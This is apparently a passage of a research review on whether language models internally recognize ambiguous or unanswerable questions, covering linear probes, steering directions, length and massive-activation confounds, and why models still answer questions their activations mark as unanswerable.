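1. Run the model over the question and record the layer-14 activation at every token.
2. Average these activations over the T tokens: h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T.
3. Train a linear probe on h̄ to separate ambiguous from clear questions.
4. Rank the numbers in h̄ by the size of their probe weights, add random noise to the top few, and keep the set whose disturbance lowers the probe's accuracy most.
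5. Train a new probe on only those numbers.

Zhang and colleagues call the selected dimensions of the residual stream "ambiguity-encoding neurons", though they are not units inside an MLP. On both datasets, the procedure selected dimension 2070 of 4,096 in Mistral, 1995 in Gemma, and 788, 1384 and 4062 in Llama.

| Model | Neurons selected | AmbigQA, full probe | AmbigQA, selected neurons | SituatedQA, full probe | SituatedQA, selected neurons |
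|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 90.7% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

Step 4 adds noise to the probe's input, not to the model's computation, so it shows only which neurons this probe relies on. Other neurons may contain the same information. A probe trained on all neurons except the selected ones would test this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one.

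Asking the models directly worked far worse than the probe. When prompted to label the question, or to choose between answering and asking for clarification, models were right 47% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A method that compares the model's uncertainty before and after it rewrites the question reached 54% to 62%. The probe had an advantage, because it learned from 800 labelled questions what these datasets count as ambiguous. For example, they count "Who is the current prime minister of Iraq?" as ambiguous, presumably because the answer depends on the date, but a model that calls it clear is not obviously wrong.

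Probes on the selected neurons also worked well when Zhang and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on the other. On 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, most of them unambiguous, these probes labelled 89% to 98.5% as clear.

Probe accuracy levels off before layer 5 in all three models, and Gemma's single-neuron probe passes 90% by layer 2. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models recognize ambiguity early. We would also expect this result if the probe were detecting wording or length, since a model can do little computation in two layers to work out that a question about "the president" needs to specify a country.

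### Steering with the selected neurons

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Zhang and colleagues built a steering direction from the model's activations on 100 ambiguous questions on which it had abstained and 100 clear questions. They used the first principal component, the axis along which these activations varied most. The two groups of questions differ in both ambiguity and abstention, so the direction mixes ambiguity with abstention. They also added a suffix to each question to reinforce the intended style of reply, which probably pushed the direction further towards abstention.

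They then added the direction to the model's activations on 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that it had answered directly, so abstention started at 0%. In some runs they changed every number in the activation, and in others only those with the largest probe weights. The table shows how often the models abstained afterwards.

| Dataset | Neurons changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
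|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Selected 1 or 3 | 18% | 52% | 13% |
| AmbigQA | Top 50 | 27% | 55% | 20% |
| AmbigQA | Top 100 | 38% | 58% | 29% |
| AmbigQA | All | 69% | 63% | 54% |
| SituatedQA | Selected 1 or 3 | 24% | 50% | 12% |
| SituatedQA | Top 50 | 33% | 63% | 16% |
| SituatedQA | Top 100 | 35% | 74% | 18% |
| SituatedQA | All | 74% | 93% | 57% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize how much the selected neurons achieve per neuron, but counting neurons can mislead. A principal component depends heavily on the values with the largest scale, so a single neuron may account for much of the vector's length.

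The judge model, GPT-4.1, was instructed to count as an abstention any reply that called the question unclear, asked for clarification or declined for lack of information, so some abstentions had nothing to do with ambiguity. After steering, for example, Gemma stopped naming Iraq's prime minister and replied that it had no access to real-time information. Mistral's abstention did concern ambiguity. When asked who has won the most men's world cups, it replied that the answer depends on the context.

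The baseline of 0% is also a problem because any disturbance that changes replies at random can only raise the rate. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons or random directions. When they subtracted the direction at the selected neurons on questions where the models had abstained, the models answered directly 17% to 56% of the time, but that test also starts from 0%.

Subtracting the direction overturned more than half of Llama's abstentions, while adding it on questions where it had abstained overturned fewer than 5%. This difference is the best evidence against a random disturbance, because disruption alone would not easily explain why the sign of the change matters.

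They did not test steering on clear questions. They argue that a system would steer only when the probe flags a question as ambiguous. The TriviaQA result suggests that the probe would wrongly flag 1.5% to 11% of clear questions, and it is unknown how steering would affect the answers to those questions.

### Could one neuron be measuring length?

Pairing the questions keeps the topic constant, but the clear versions are longer. Adding "in Russia" to the president question lengthens it from six words to eight, and the NBA rewrite goes from eight to ten. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting longer questions, or ones that contain a country or a year. It could also detect style, since users typed the original queries and annotators wrote the AmbigQA rewrites. Transfer between the datasets does little to rule out these explanations, because both datasets make a question clear by adding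 detail.

Zhang and colleagues report no baseline that uses only length or only words. Kazei compares probes with a classifier based on a prompt's year, domain, length and keywords, and notes that probing studies usually omit this control.

In Mistral's case, a known quirk of transformers could turn length into a strong signal. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few numbers inside a model are above 100 in size and roughly 1,000 times the typical number or more. They occur at fixed positions in the activation and only at a few tokens, such as the first one. In Mistral 7B, the position is 2070, the same as Zhang's ambiguity neuron. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since there are 4,096 positions, but Sun and colleagues studied earlier versions of Mistral, and neither paper mentions the connection.

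These huge values barely depend on the text. In Llama 2 7B, the largest one averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6%. Such a value can provide little information at its own token about whether a question is ambiguous. But step 2 of Zhang's method averages over all tokens, so the result depends on the number of tokens.

Suppose the first token has a value of 300 at position 2070 and all other tokens have values near 0. If the ambiguous president question has 8 tokens and the clear version has 10, the averages are

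300 / 8 = 37.5 and 300 / 10 = 30

A cutoff of 34 separates the two versions without any information about what they mean.

Other findings fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues found that Mistral's massive activations appear at layer 2 and then stay almost constant through most of the network, much as the accuracy of Zhang's probes rises early and then levels off. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) showed in *House of Cards* that when a Mistral prompt begins with the usual start-of-text marker, the marker has a massive activation and the first full stop no longer does. That leaves fewer huge values to average, which is close to the situation in the example. Sun and colleagues also found massive activations on some digits in dates and years in Llama 2 70B, so a neuron of this kind could also respond to an added date.

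Length may not be the whole explanation. An ambiguous question with 12 tokens would average 25 in the example, and the same cutoff would label it clear. For length alone to give more than 90% accuracy, nearly every clear question would have to be longer than nearly every ambiguous one, not just longer than its own original. Comparing question lengths in the two datasets would quickly test this. Another useful check would be whether the neurons selected in Llama and Gemma are positions of massive activations, which both model families have.

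If the neurons Zhang steered have massive activations, the steering results also need rechecking. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set these activations to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. It rose from 5 to about 26 million in Mistral 7B and from 6 to over 10²⁴ in Gemma 7B. Replacing the activations with their averages barely changed perplexity. Steering such a neuron may therefore interfere with something the model needs for all text, although Zhang's steered models still wrote fluent replies.

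Better controls are fairly easy to add. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) leaves the first token out of the average, which would remove most of the effect in the example. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* subtracts the effect of length, which lowered its probe's AUROC only from 0.88 to 0.84, while length alone reached 0.66. This subtraction would only partly correct Zhang's neurons, because it removes only a linear effect, and dividing by the number of tokens makes the effect of length nonlinear.

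A more direct test would add an irrelevant phrase of the same length, as in "Who was the president in 1989, by chance?" More closely matched pairs may also make the signal look weaker. Itai and colleagues built an ambiguity direction from minimal pairs, and it separates ambiguous from clear questions only weakly.

### Ambiguity in medical questions

A probe that reads only the last token avoids the averaging problem. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe to distinguish medical exam questions from vaguer versions, which a language model wrote by removing details, using broader terms or introducing mild contradictions. Across four models and three datasets, the probe's AUROC was 0.89 to nearly 1, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for semantic entropy.

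The best layers in Llama 3.1 8B were 28 to 32, but Zhang's probes levelled off before layer 5 in the same model. Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of token. Even in the earliest layers, an average over the whole question includes information from every word, whereas the last token only gets information about earlier words through attention.

The probe could still be relying on question length, since removing details shortens a question. In the paper's example, a question about an itchy rash scored 0.82 for ambiguity, while a version twice as long, with details about a new lotion and the absence of fever, scored 0.39. The probe could also be using the style of the model that wrote the vague versions. It beat the other methods even with only 64 training questions, which suggests that the two kinds of question are very easy to tell apart, whether by ambiguity or by these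 other cues.

Liu and colleagues also replaced each question that the probe flagged with its clear version, as if the user had supplied the missing details. The models' accuracy rose by 5 to 17.5 percentage points. However, all the test questions were ambiguous, so a detector that flagged everything would have replaced every one of them. The experiment shows that clarification helps, but it doesn't test whether the probe would avoid asking users to clarify questions that are already clear.

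### Ambiguity or missing knowledge?

A model should ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous, and consult a source or say "I don't know" when the question is about an unfamiliar fact. Researchers call uncertainty from the input "aleatoric" and uncertainty from the model's lack of knowledge "epistemic". A useful internal signal would distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty.

A model's answers often don't show whether a question is ambiguous. Sampled answers may vary because the question has several readings or because the model is guessing. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) points out that answers to an ambiguous question can also agree, when different readings lead to the same answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B had lower uncertainty scores on ambiguous questions than on questions it got wrong, because the model can settle on one reading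 and answer it consistently. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a proof that scores based on agreement between answers are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when there is no ambiguity.

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to find the distinction in activations in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, using ordinary text instead of questions. They compare "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. A small model may be unsure of the next word in both cases, but more knowledge would help only in the first.

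Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in. They measured each model's uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A model has an entropy of 2 bits if it divides its probability equally among four words, and 0.14 bits if it gives 98% to one word and 2% to another. One study took Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended and selected tokens for which LLaMA 7B had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. It labelled a token knowable if a larger LLaMA model had an entropy near zero, and unknowable if the larger model's entropy was also 2 to 3 bits. It trained a probe to predict the label from the small model's activations.

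Ahdritz and colleagues restricted the small model's entropy to a narrow range, so this tests the kind of uncertainty rather than its amount. A classifier based on the small model's entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.54, while the linear probe reached 0.93 or 0.94, depending on the larger model. They also balanced the token just before the prediction so that the probe couldn't rely on it. A probe trained on Wikipedia reached 0.79 to 0.88 on code, European Parliament proceedings and question-and-answer forums. The tests left out tokens between the two categories. Including them lowered accuracy for one pair of models from the high 80s to about 75%.

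They also tried a method without a probe. They showed the model the text with one of its own candidate words filled in, then repeated the text and checked whether the model copied the word. They expected the model to copy more readily when it lacked knowledge, since that word could supply the missing fact. In LLaMA 7B, the method gave AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's entropy. In Pythia, another model family, the method did no better than entropy.

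The probe may partly predict what type of word comes next. Knowable tokens were often dates, names and technical terms, and a model can predict that a date comes next without any information about whether a larger model could supply it. The unknowable category is also broader than ambiguity. "Vänern is" could continue in many ways, but nobody would ask its writer to clarify it. Ahdritz's results therefore make it plausible that models represent the two sources of uncertainty differently, but they don't show that an ambiguous question activates the same signal. A more direct test would compare clear and ambiguous questions, both about facts the model can recall and about facts it can't. Zhang and colleagues did not sort their questions by whether the models could recall the answers.

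### The boundary depends on what is held fixed

Even with perfect measurements, the division between the two kinds of uncertainty would depend on how one sets up the problem. Liang and colleagues explain that it is defined only relative to the inputs, the possible outputs, the set of models under consideration and the distribution of the data. Once these are fixed, a standard formula splits the total:

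H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x]

Here x is the input, y the answer and θ the model's parameters. The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain on average even if one knew the right parameters. The second is epistemic uncertainty, the amount by which learning the right parameters would reduce the uncertainty.

Liang and colleagues give the example of two classes that overlap on one feature but may separate when a second is added. The same thing can happen with a question. Suppose half the people who ask "Who was the president in 1990?" mean the United States, where the answer is George H. W. Bush, and half mean France, where it is François Mitterrand. A model can't do better than 50–50 from the words alone, however much it is trained. Now suppose the input also includes a code for the user's country that always shows which president they mean. A model that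 hasn't learned what the codes stand for is still at 50–50, but more training would help.

| Input | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| The question and a code the model hasn't learned | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| The question and a code the model has learned | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the model gives the same two answers with the same probabilities, but all the uncertainty moves from one category to the other. Ahdritz's labels can shift similarly, because a token that LLaMA 65B cannot predict counts as unknowable until a better model predicts it.

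Whether a question is ambiguous depends most on how much of the conversation counts as the input. If the user has just been discussing French politics, "Who was the president in 1990?" is no longer ambiguous. A signal for ambiguity should weaken after that discussion but stay strong after an equally long discussion of the weather. Zhang and colleagues presented each question without any earlier conversation, so their results don't show whether the neurons they selected would pass this test.

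## Why models answer questions they have recognized as unanswerable

Llama 3.1 8B often answers unanswerable questions even though they can be distinguished from answerable ones using its activations. A linear probe on its layer-15 activations separates the two kinds of question with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each kind) of 97.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the model abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

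The questions were the 3,369 in SelfAware. The probe used the last token of the prompt, and a small Qwen model judged whether each reply was an answer or an abstention. The table also gives each group's average score on the difference in means, where a positive score marks a question as answerable.

| Question | Reply | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Answered | 1,696 | +1.43 |
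| Answerable | Abstained | 641 | +1.56 |
| Unanswerable | Abstained | 252 | −1.47 |
| Unanswerable | Answered | 780 | −1.82 |

The unanswerable questions that Llama answered score about a third of a standard deviation lower than those it declined. If this signal caused Llama to abstain, it should abstain most on the questions with the lowest scores. Llama also declined 27% of the answerable questions, a larger share than of the unanswerable ones. Some of those abstentions are probably justified, since a model of this size can't answer every trivia question correctly.

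The headline figures may overstate the gap. Wording alone separates SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions well, so the probe may largely detect style. Many of the unanswerable questions can also be discussed sensibly. For example, a model can reasonably set out both views on whether we invented or discovered math, but a judge that must choose between "answered" and "abstained" would probably count this as an answer.

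Another probe, trained to predict when Llama would correctly abstain, reached only 74.1%, but the activations could still encode the decision. Kazei argues that the late activation just before the reply must encode it, because the model itself makes the decision. This holds to the extent that the first word of the reply settles whether the model will abstain.

### Attempts to close the gap

The Llama experiment did not include steering. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to close a similar gap in medical triage, where a model must notice that a patient needs urgent care. Qwen 2.5 7B caught 45% of 144 dangerous cases, while a probe on its activations separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

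Researchers tried three interventions on Qwen and one on Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through thousands of named medical concepts that a user can overwrite.

| Intervention | Missed dangers corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting danger-related concepts in Steerling | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Overwriting random concepts in Steerling | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
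| Raising 20 sparse autoencoder features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 22 in Qwen | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Adding a correction direction at layer 23 in Qwen, ten times as strongly | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Each correction direction was the difference in means between dangerous cases Qwen caught and those it missed. Even the best result left three quarters of the errors uncorrected.

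The probe's score probably overstates what Qwen recognizes. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A detector that only distinguished physician-written cases from real messages would have an AUROC of 0.83. The sparse autoencoder's failure is also weak evidence against the method in general, because Basu and colleagues trained theirs on about 63,000 tokens and it used about 1,455 features per token, too many to be considered sparse.

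Using a probe to trigger an instruction to abstain has also given mixed results. It worked well when Liu and colleagues tried it on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports no benefit in Qwen3-4B-Thinking. That model's abstention accuracy was 79.4% when the prompt told it to stop if information was missing, and 79.2% with the probe. With the probe, it also abstained on 33% of the questions it should have answered. A version trained to abstain reached 83.4% accuracy and abstained on 18% of the questions it should have answered. A probe may add little once a prompt gets the model to abstain on most of the questions it recognizes as unanswerable.

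### Impossible mathematics and code

Impossible problems provide a cleaner test than SelfAware because formal rules determine whether they have an answer. Du and Hu used 800 pairs of math prompts and 800 pairs of Python prompts. Each pair asks for the same kind of operation, once with a valid input and once with an invalid one. For example, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, and the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` raises an error because numbers have no `startswith` method. Models sometimes answer 0 to the first and True to the second.

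Du and Hu looked for a direction that marks impossibility in 11 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. At one layer of each model, they took these steps:

1. Record the activation h at the last token of every prompt.
2. Find the 100 axes along which the answerable training prompts vary most, and remove them from every activation. Call what remains R.
3. Compute the difference in means of R between impossible and answerable prompts, and scale it to length 1. Call this direction d.
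4. Score each new prompt by the cosine similarity between its R and d.

The second step removes variation found among answerable prompts, such as differences in topic and format. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first depends on the topic and ranges from −10 to 10, while the second is 0 for a solvable problem and 1 for an impossible one. If the impossible training prompts average 2 higher on the first number, the difference in means is (2, 1), and a prompt's score along that direction depends mostly on its topic. Removing the first number's axis leaves (0, 1), which separates the two kinds of problem perfectly.

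AUROC averaged 0.939 across models and subjects, ranging from 0.841 to 0.993. Without the removal step it averaged 0.907, so the step helps but isn't essential. A more flexible linear classifier did at least as well on the full activations in three of four tests.

Prompt length can't explain these results, since it gives an AUROC of 0.498. Difficulty explains little, because the direction separated hard from easy answerable problems with an AUROC of only 0.61. The paper's main controls don't include a classifier that sees only the words, so they don't test how much surface cues explain. A zero after a division sign, for example, is both a surface cue and the reason the problem is impossible. A few labels are also debatable. For example, the dataset treats the number of ways to choose 10 items from 3 as having no answer, although the usual convention makes it 0.

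The average also hides large differences between kinds of problem. Across eight models, the AUROC was 0.97 to 1.00 for division by zero, 0.67 to 0.87 for undefined trigonometric functions (the category that includes the cotangent of −540°), and 0.63 to 0.89 for Python expressions that use a nonexistent method, like the startswith example. So in Du and Hu's two introductory examples, a model may answer because it did not recognize that the problem was impossible.

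### Recognition, remarks and refusals

Du and Hu compared the impossibility direction with a safety refusal direction, which they computed from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The cosine between them averaged 0.087 and ranged from 0.020 to 0.130, so the two directions are close to perpendicular, although their similarity is above chance. Without the removal step, the average was 0.240, and the cosine reached 0.78 for Gemma 3 4B on code. Du and Hu attribute about 81% of the size of these larger cosines to the shared variation in topic and format.

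The right reply to an impossible problem is "undefined" or "this raises a TypeError" rather than a refusal, so a low cosine with safety refusal is not surprising. Du and Hu therefore also built a direction for each of four models from the model's own behaviour. Using only impossible prompts, they took the average activation before replies that remarked on the problem and subtracted the average before replies that just gave an answer.

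| Pair of directions | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Impossibility and safety refusal | 0.09 |
| Impossibility and remarks on invalidity | 0.40 |
| Remarks on invalidity and safety refusal | 0.08 |

The cosine of 0.40 is direct evidence that recognizing a problem and acting on it involve partly different activations. The cosine ranges from 0.16 to 0.59 across the six main comparisons, and 0.40 is probably an underestimate because each behaviour direction came from about 50 prompts. Random error in so small a sample usually pushes the cosine between two related directions towards zero.

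In the same data, models failed less often than the examples suggest. Without steering, the four models remarked on the invalidity in 184 of 386 replies (48%), even though every prompt began with "Answer concisely", which may discourage such remarks. None of the replies contained an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer".

### Steering in both directions

To test whether the impossibility direction affects replies, Du and Hu added it while models worked on solvable problems and subtracted it while they worked on impossible ones. They counted only prompts where the unsteered reply had been appropriate. Steering succeeded if the model called a solvable problem invalid or answered an impossible one. The table shows, in percentage points, the success rate at the best steering strength minus the rate for a random direction of equal size.

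| Model | Math, added | Math, subtracted | Code, added | Code, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

All the effects are positive, so the direction is hard to dismiss as a by-product of other computation. The subtraction results matter most, because they show that models rely on something along this direction when they remark on an impossible problem. But each subtraction figure comes from only 15 to 29 prompts, and choosing the best of four strengths on the same prompts inflates the numbers. Steering at the second-highest strength also made 32% to 46% of replies from the Gemma and Qwen models incoherent, compared with about 10% from Mistral.

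The labeling is another weakness. A language model helped label the replies using a written rubric, and the first author reviewed uncertain cases but not every reply. For Mistral on code, a second check rejected 10 of 37 apparent successes because the model had answered normally and then added an irrelevant warning. An earlier version of the analysis searched for keywords instead of using the rubric. Under the rubric, 17 of 24 effects were smaller, and one fell from 34 points to 4 because garbled replies no longer counted. The Qwen3-8B labels were not checked a second time, but excluding that model doesn't change the overall results.

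The effects were weaker for questions about SQuAD 2.0 passages. Adding a direction computed from these questions raised abstention by 4 to 24 points. Du and Hu could not measure the effect of subtracting it, because the models had abstained on at most four of the unanswerable questions. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026) similarly found that measuring how far an activation lies from those of answerable prompts worked reliably for mathematics but not for factual prompts.

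### The signal before chat training

The impossibility signal is already present before chat training. In six base models, Du and Hu detected impossible math problems with AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99. The signal's direction also had low cosine similarity to the safety-refusal direction in these models. This similarity differed by an average of 0.037 between the base and chat versions, and by almost nothing in the one pair that the developer, Meta, confirms had the same pretraining.

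Du and Hu take this as evidence that chat training did not cause the separation between recognition and refusal. The evidence for early recognition is good, but the evidence about refusal is weaker. A base model has learned little refusal behaviour, and the direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts may mostly reflect the prompts' content. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model refused so rarely that they could not confirm its direction was related to refusing.

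### Not routed, or too weak?

Du and Hu conclude that models answer impossible problems because of a routing failure. They argue that the activations contain a usable "no admissible answer" signal, but that the refusal pathway formed during chat training does not use it.

The cosines alone can't establish this. A cosine near zero shows that two signals are different, but one can still strongly influence the other, because a later layer can read one direction and write along a perpendicular one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for unknown names activate "can't answer" features, and the two don't need to point the same way for this to happen.

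The steering results suggest that the impossibility signal can affect what the models say, but the doses were very large. Du and Hu used doses of 5, 10, 20 and 40 standard deviations of the activations along the direction. If scores are roughly normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.939 means that the averages for solvable and impossible problems are only about 2 standard deviations apart. Adding the direction at doses below 20 never had an effect of 30 points or more. The natural signal may be too weak to change most replies, much as Che and Li found when they set Gemma's unknown-name feature to values within its normal range.

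Another of Du and Hu's findings fits this explanation. The more closely the impossibility direction aligned with the remarks direction, the smaller the dose needed to suppress remarks (rank correlation −0.86). They found this pattern after the fact, in only eight combinations of model and subject, so it is suggestive at best.

### Readable in the wrong direction

A signal might also be easy to read along a direction that has little effect on the reply. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They computed a range of directions

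w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ measures how much the activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number they chose. When λ is very large, w points the same way as the difference in means. When λ is smaller, w gives less weight to axes with a lot of variation within each class, as a good probe does. They then compared how well each direction detected a property and how well it steered, choosing strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally.

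For truthfulness, steering along the best detector's direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference in means. For sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well. So a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether its direction affects behaviour, although this varies by property.

The choice of direction mattered less for abstention. Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set about people and things of varying popularity, and sampled several answers to each. They computed directions between questions that produced no correct answer and questions that produced at least one. In Llama, steering with the difference in means raised abstention on one group of wrong answers by 44 points, compared with 32 for the probe-like direction. The two directions were almost equally effective in Qwen and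 Gemma. So a badly chosen direction can't be the main reason steering fails to produce abstention in these models.

The model's confidence in its answer mattered much more. Sadeghi and Becker called an error uncertain if at most two of five further samples repeated it, and confident if at least four did. The table shows how many percentage points abstention rose after steering towards "unknown".

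| Original answer and direction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error, difference in means | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain error, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident error, difference in means | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answer, difference in means | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Abstention seems to compete with the most likely answer. Suppose that answer scores 1 point higher than "I don't know" when the model makes an uncertain error, and 5 points higher when it makes a confident one. Adding 2 points to "I don't know" would make the model abstain only in the uncertain case. Similarly, a recognition signal of fixed strength could be too weak to make the model abstain whenever a question strongly suggests a particular answer, as a request for the cotangent of an angle suggests a number.

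This experiment is more about abstention than recognition. The models had already abstained on 68% to 92% of the questions in the "no correct answer" group, so the direction mostly indicates that a model is about to abstain. Sadeghi and Becker did not compute a direction from only the questions that the models answered wrongly.

Low confidence in an answer doesn't reliably indicate that the question is unanswerable. In five models, Wagner found that confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones, but barely separated wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. A model that abstained only when its confidence was low would treat an unanswerable question much like a hard one, and would answer either if it could easily produce a plausible reply.

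### A probe that reads the first word of a refusal

A probe can also detect the reply the model is about to give, which can be mistaken for recognition. Kazei trained a probe on the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B to separate questions the model would decline from those it would get wrong. Its AUROC was 0.944, and it was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier based on the prompt alone.

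The last layer's activation is one step away from the next-word probabilities, so Kazei applied that step to the probe's direction to see which words it makes more likely. The top ten were all versions of "as", and the next was "there". Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and "there" is their second most common opening. So the probe mostly detects how the reply will begin. It does measure something in the model beyond the question's wording, namely an abstention signal.

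Steering along this direction also affected how the model opened its replies more than the knowledge behind them. Kazei ran each test on 30 questions. A strong push away from refusal turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct. For questions the model had answered correctly, a push towards refusal of about 0.9 times the activation's length made 63% of replies open with refusal words, yet 57% of the replies still gave the correct answer.

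Qwen also seems to abstain on only one kind of question. All 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended. It declined none of the 153 obscure questions about earlier events, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and that a recent date triggers abstention, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default. Llama 3.2 3B, by contrast, declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it could not answer correctly. If chat training ties abstention to particular cues such as dates, a model may recognize other unanswerable questions without having learned to decline them.

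### Abstaining because "Unknown" is an option

Models can also abstain from questions they are able to answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems in which a statement was either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered average accuracy from 79% to 60%, and the models chose the new option 34.5% of the time. Using "Cerulean" instead had a similar effect, so the word itself hardly mattered. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

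When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model worked out some of these answers and guessed the rest, that score means it worked out only about a third. Many of the abstentions may therefore have reflected real uncertainty. The models also abstained more on problems that needed more steps, and chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer.

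In a separate test, the researchers asked the models whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the problem was unanswerable. The models gave the second reason 94.6% to 100% of the time. A model's own explanation is therefore a poor way to tell whether it has recognized a question as unanswerable.

A simpler explanation may be that these replies are wrong answers, not refusals to answer. In a logic problem, "Unknown" can mean that the premises do not settle whether the statement is true, so a model that chooses it after failing to find a proof has made a mistaken claim about the problem. This would also explain why adding the option to four-choice exam questions had little effect, even on a set of reasoning questions where the models' accuracy was only 51% to 73%.

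Ling and colleagues argue instead that the later layers override an answer the model has already worked out. Some of the written reasoning supports this. In 41% of the abstentions, a separate model classified the reasoning as having reached the correct answer. This figure is rough because the classifier was wrong about a third of the time even when "Unknown" was not an option.

The researchers also converted each layer's activation in Olmo 3 7B, an open model, into word probabilities. Adding the option made "Unknown" more likely mainly in the later layers, and the effect was largest in the version trained to follow instructions. This is consistent with an override, but also with the model concluding earlier that the premises were insufficient and choosing the word for that conclusion only near the end.

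## Does a probe trained on one kind of unanswerable question detect the others?

Kamiński and colleagues found in October 2026 that probes transferred well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason. When the reasons differed, as with math problems that lack information and questions that nobody can answer, transfer ranged from excellent to worse than guessing, depending on the model, the layer and the pair of datasets. If every unanswerable question produced the same signal, probes should have transferred well in these cases too.

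### Six models and six datasets

The study used two datasets for each of three reasons:

| Why there is no answer | Datasets |
|---|---|
| The math problem omits something | SUM, UMWP |
| The passage omits the answer | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue |
| Nobody knows | SelfAware, KUQ |

Each dataset had about 600 questions, half of them answerable. The six open models had 8 to 31 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families.

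For each model and dataset, Kamiński and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt, then applied it unchanged to the other datasets. They compared all of a model's probes at the layer where probes did best on held-out questions from their own datasets, so performance on other datasets did not affect the choice of layer. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.47 to 0.52, close to chance, as expected.

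The math category is less uniform than it appears in the table. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, created SUM by having OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems. Some rewrites are vague rather than strictly incomplete, such as one that asks about subsets of "some positive integers" where the original specified the numbers from 1 to 2,015. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 87% of the rewrites correct, so some labels are probably wrong.

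### Transfer within and between reasons

The table shows the range of AUROC across the six models. Where it names two datasets with "and", the range covers both directions of transfer.

| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset (average per model) | 0.94–0.98 |
| SUM and UMWP | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue | 0.77–0.90 |
| Math and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen on four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
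| Math and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen on all six | 0.38–0.94 |
| Math and MuSiQue, layer chosen on all six | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transfer well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason. This confirms in newer models what Slobodkin and colleagues found for passages, and extends it to mathematics. Wording is unlikely to explain the transfer, because a word-only classifier scored 0.44 to 0.72 lower than the probes on the math and passage datasets.

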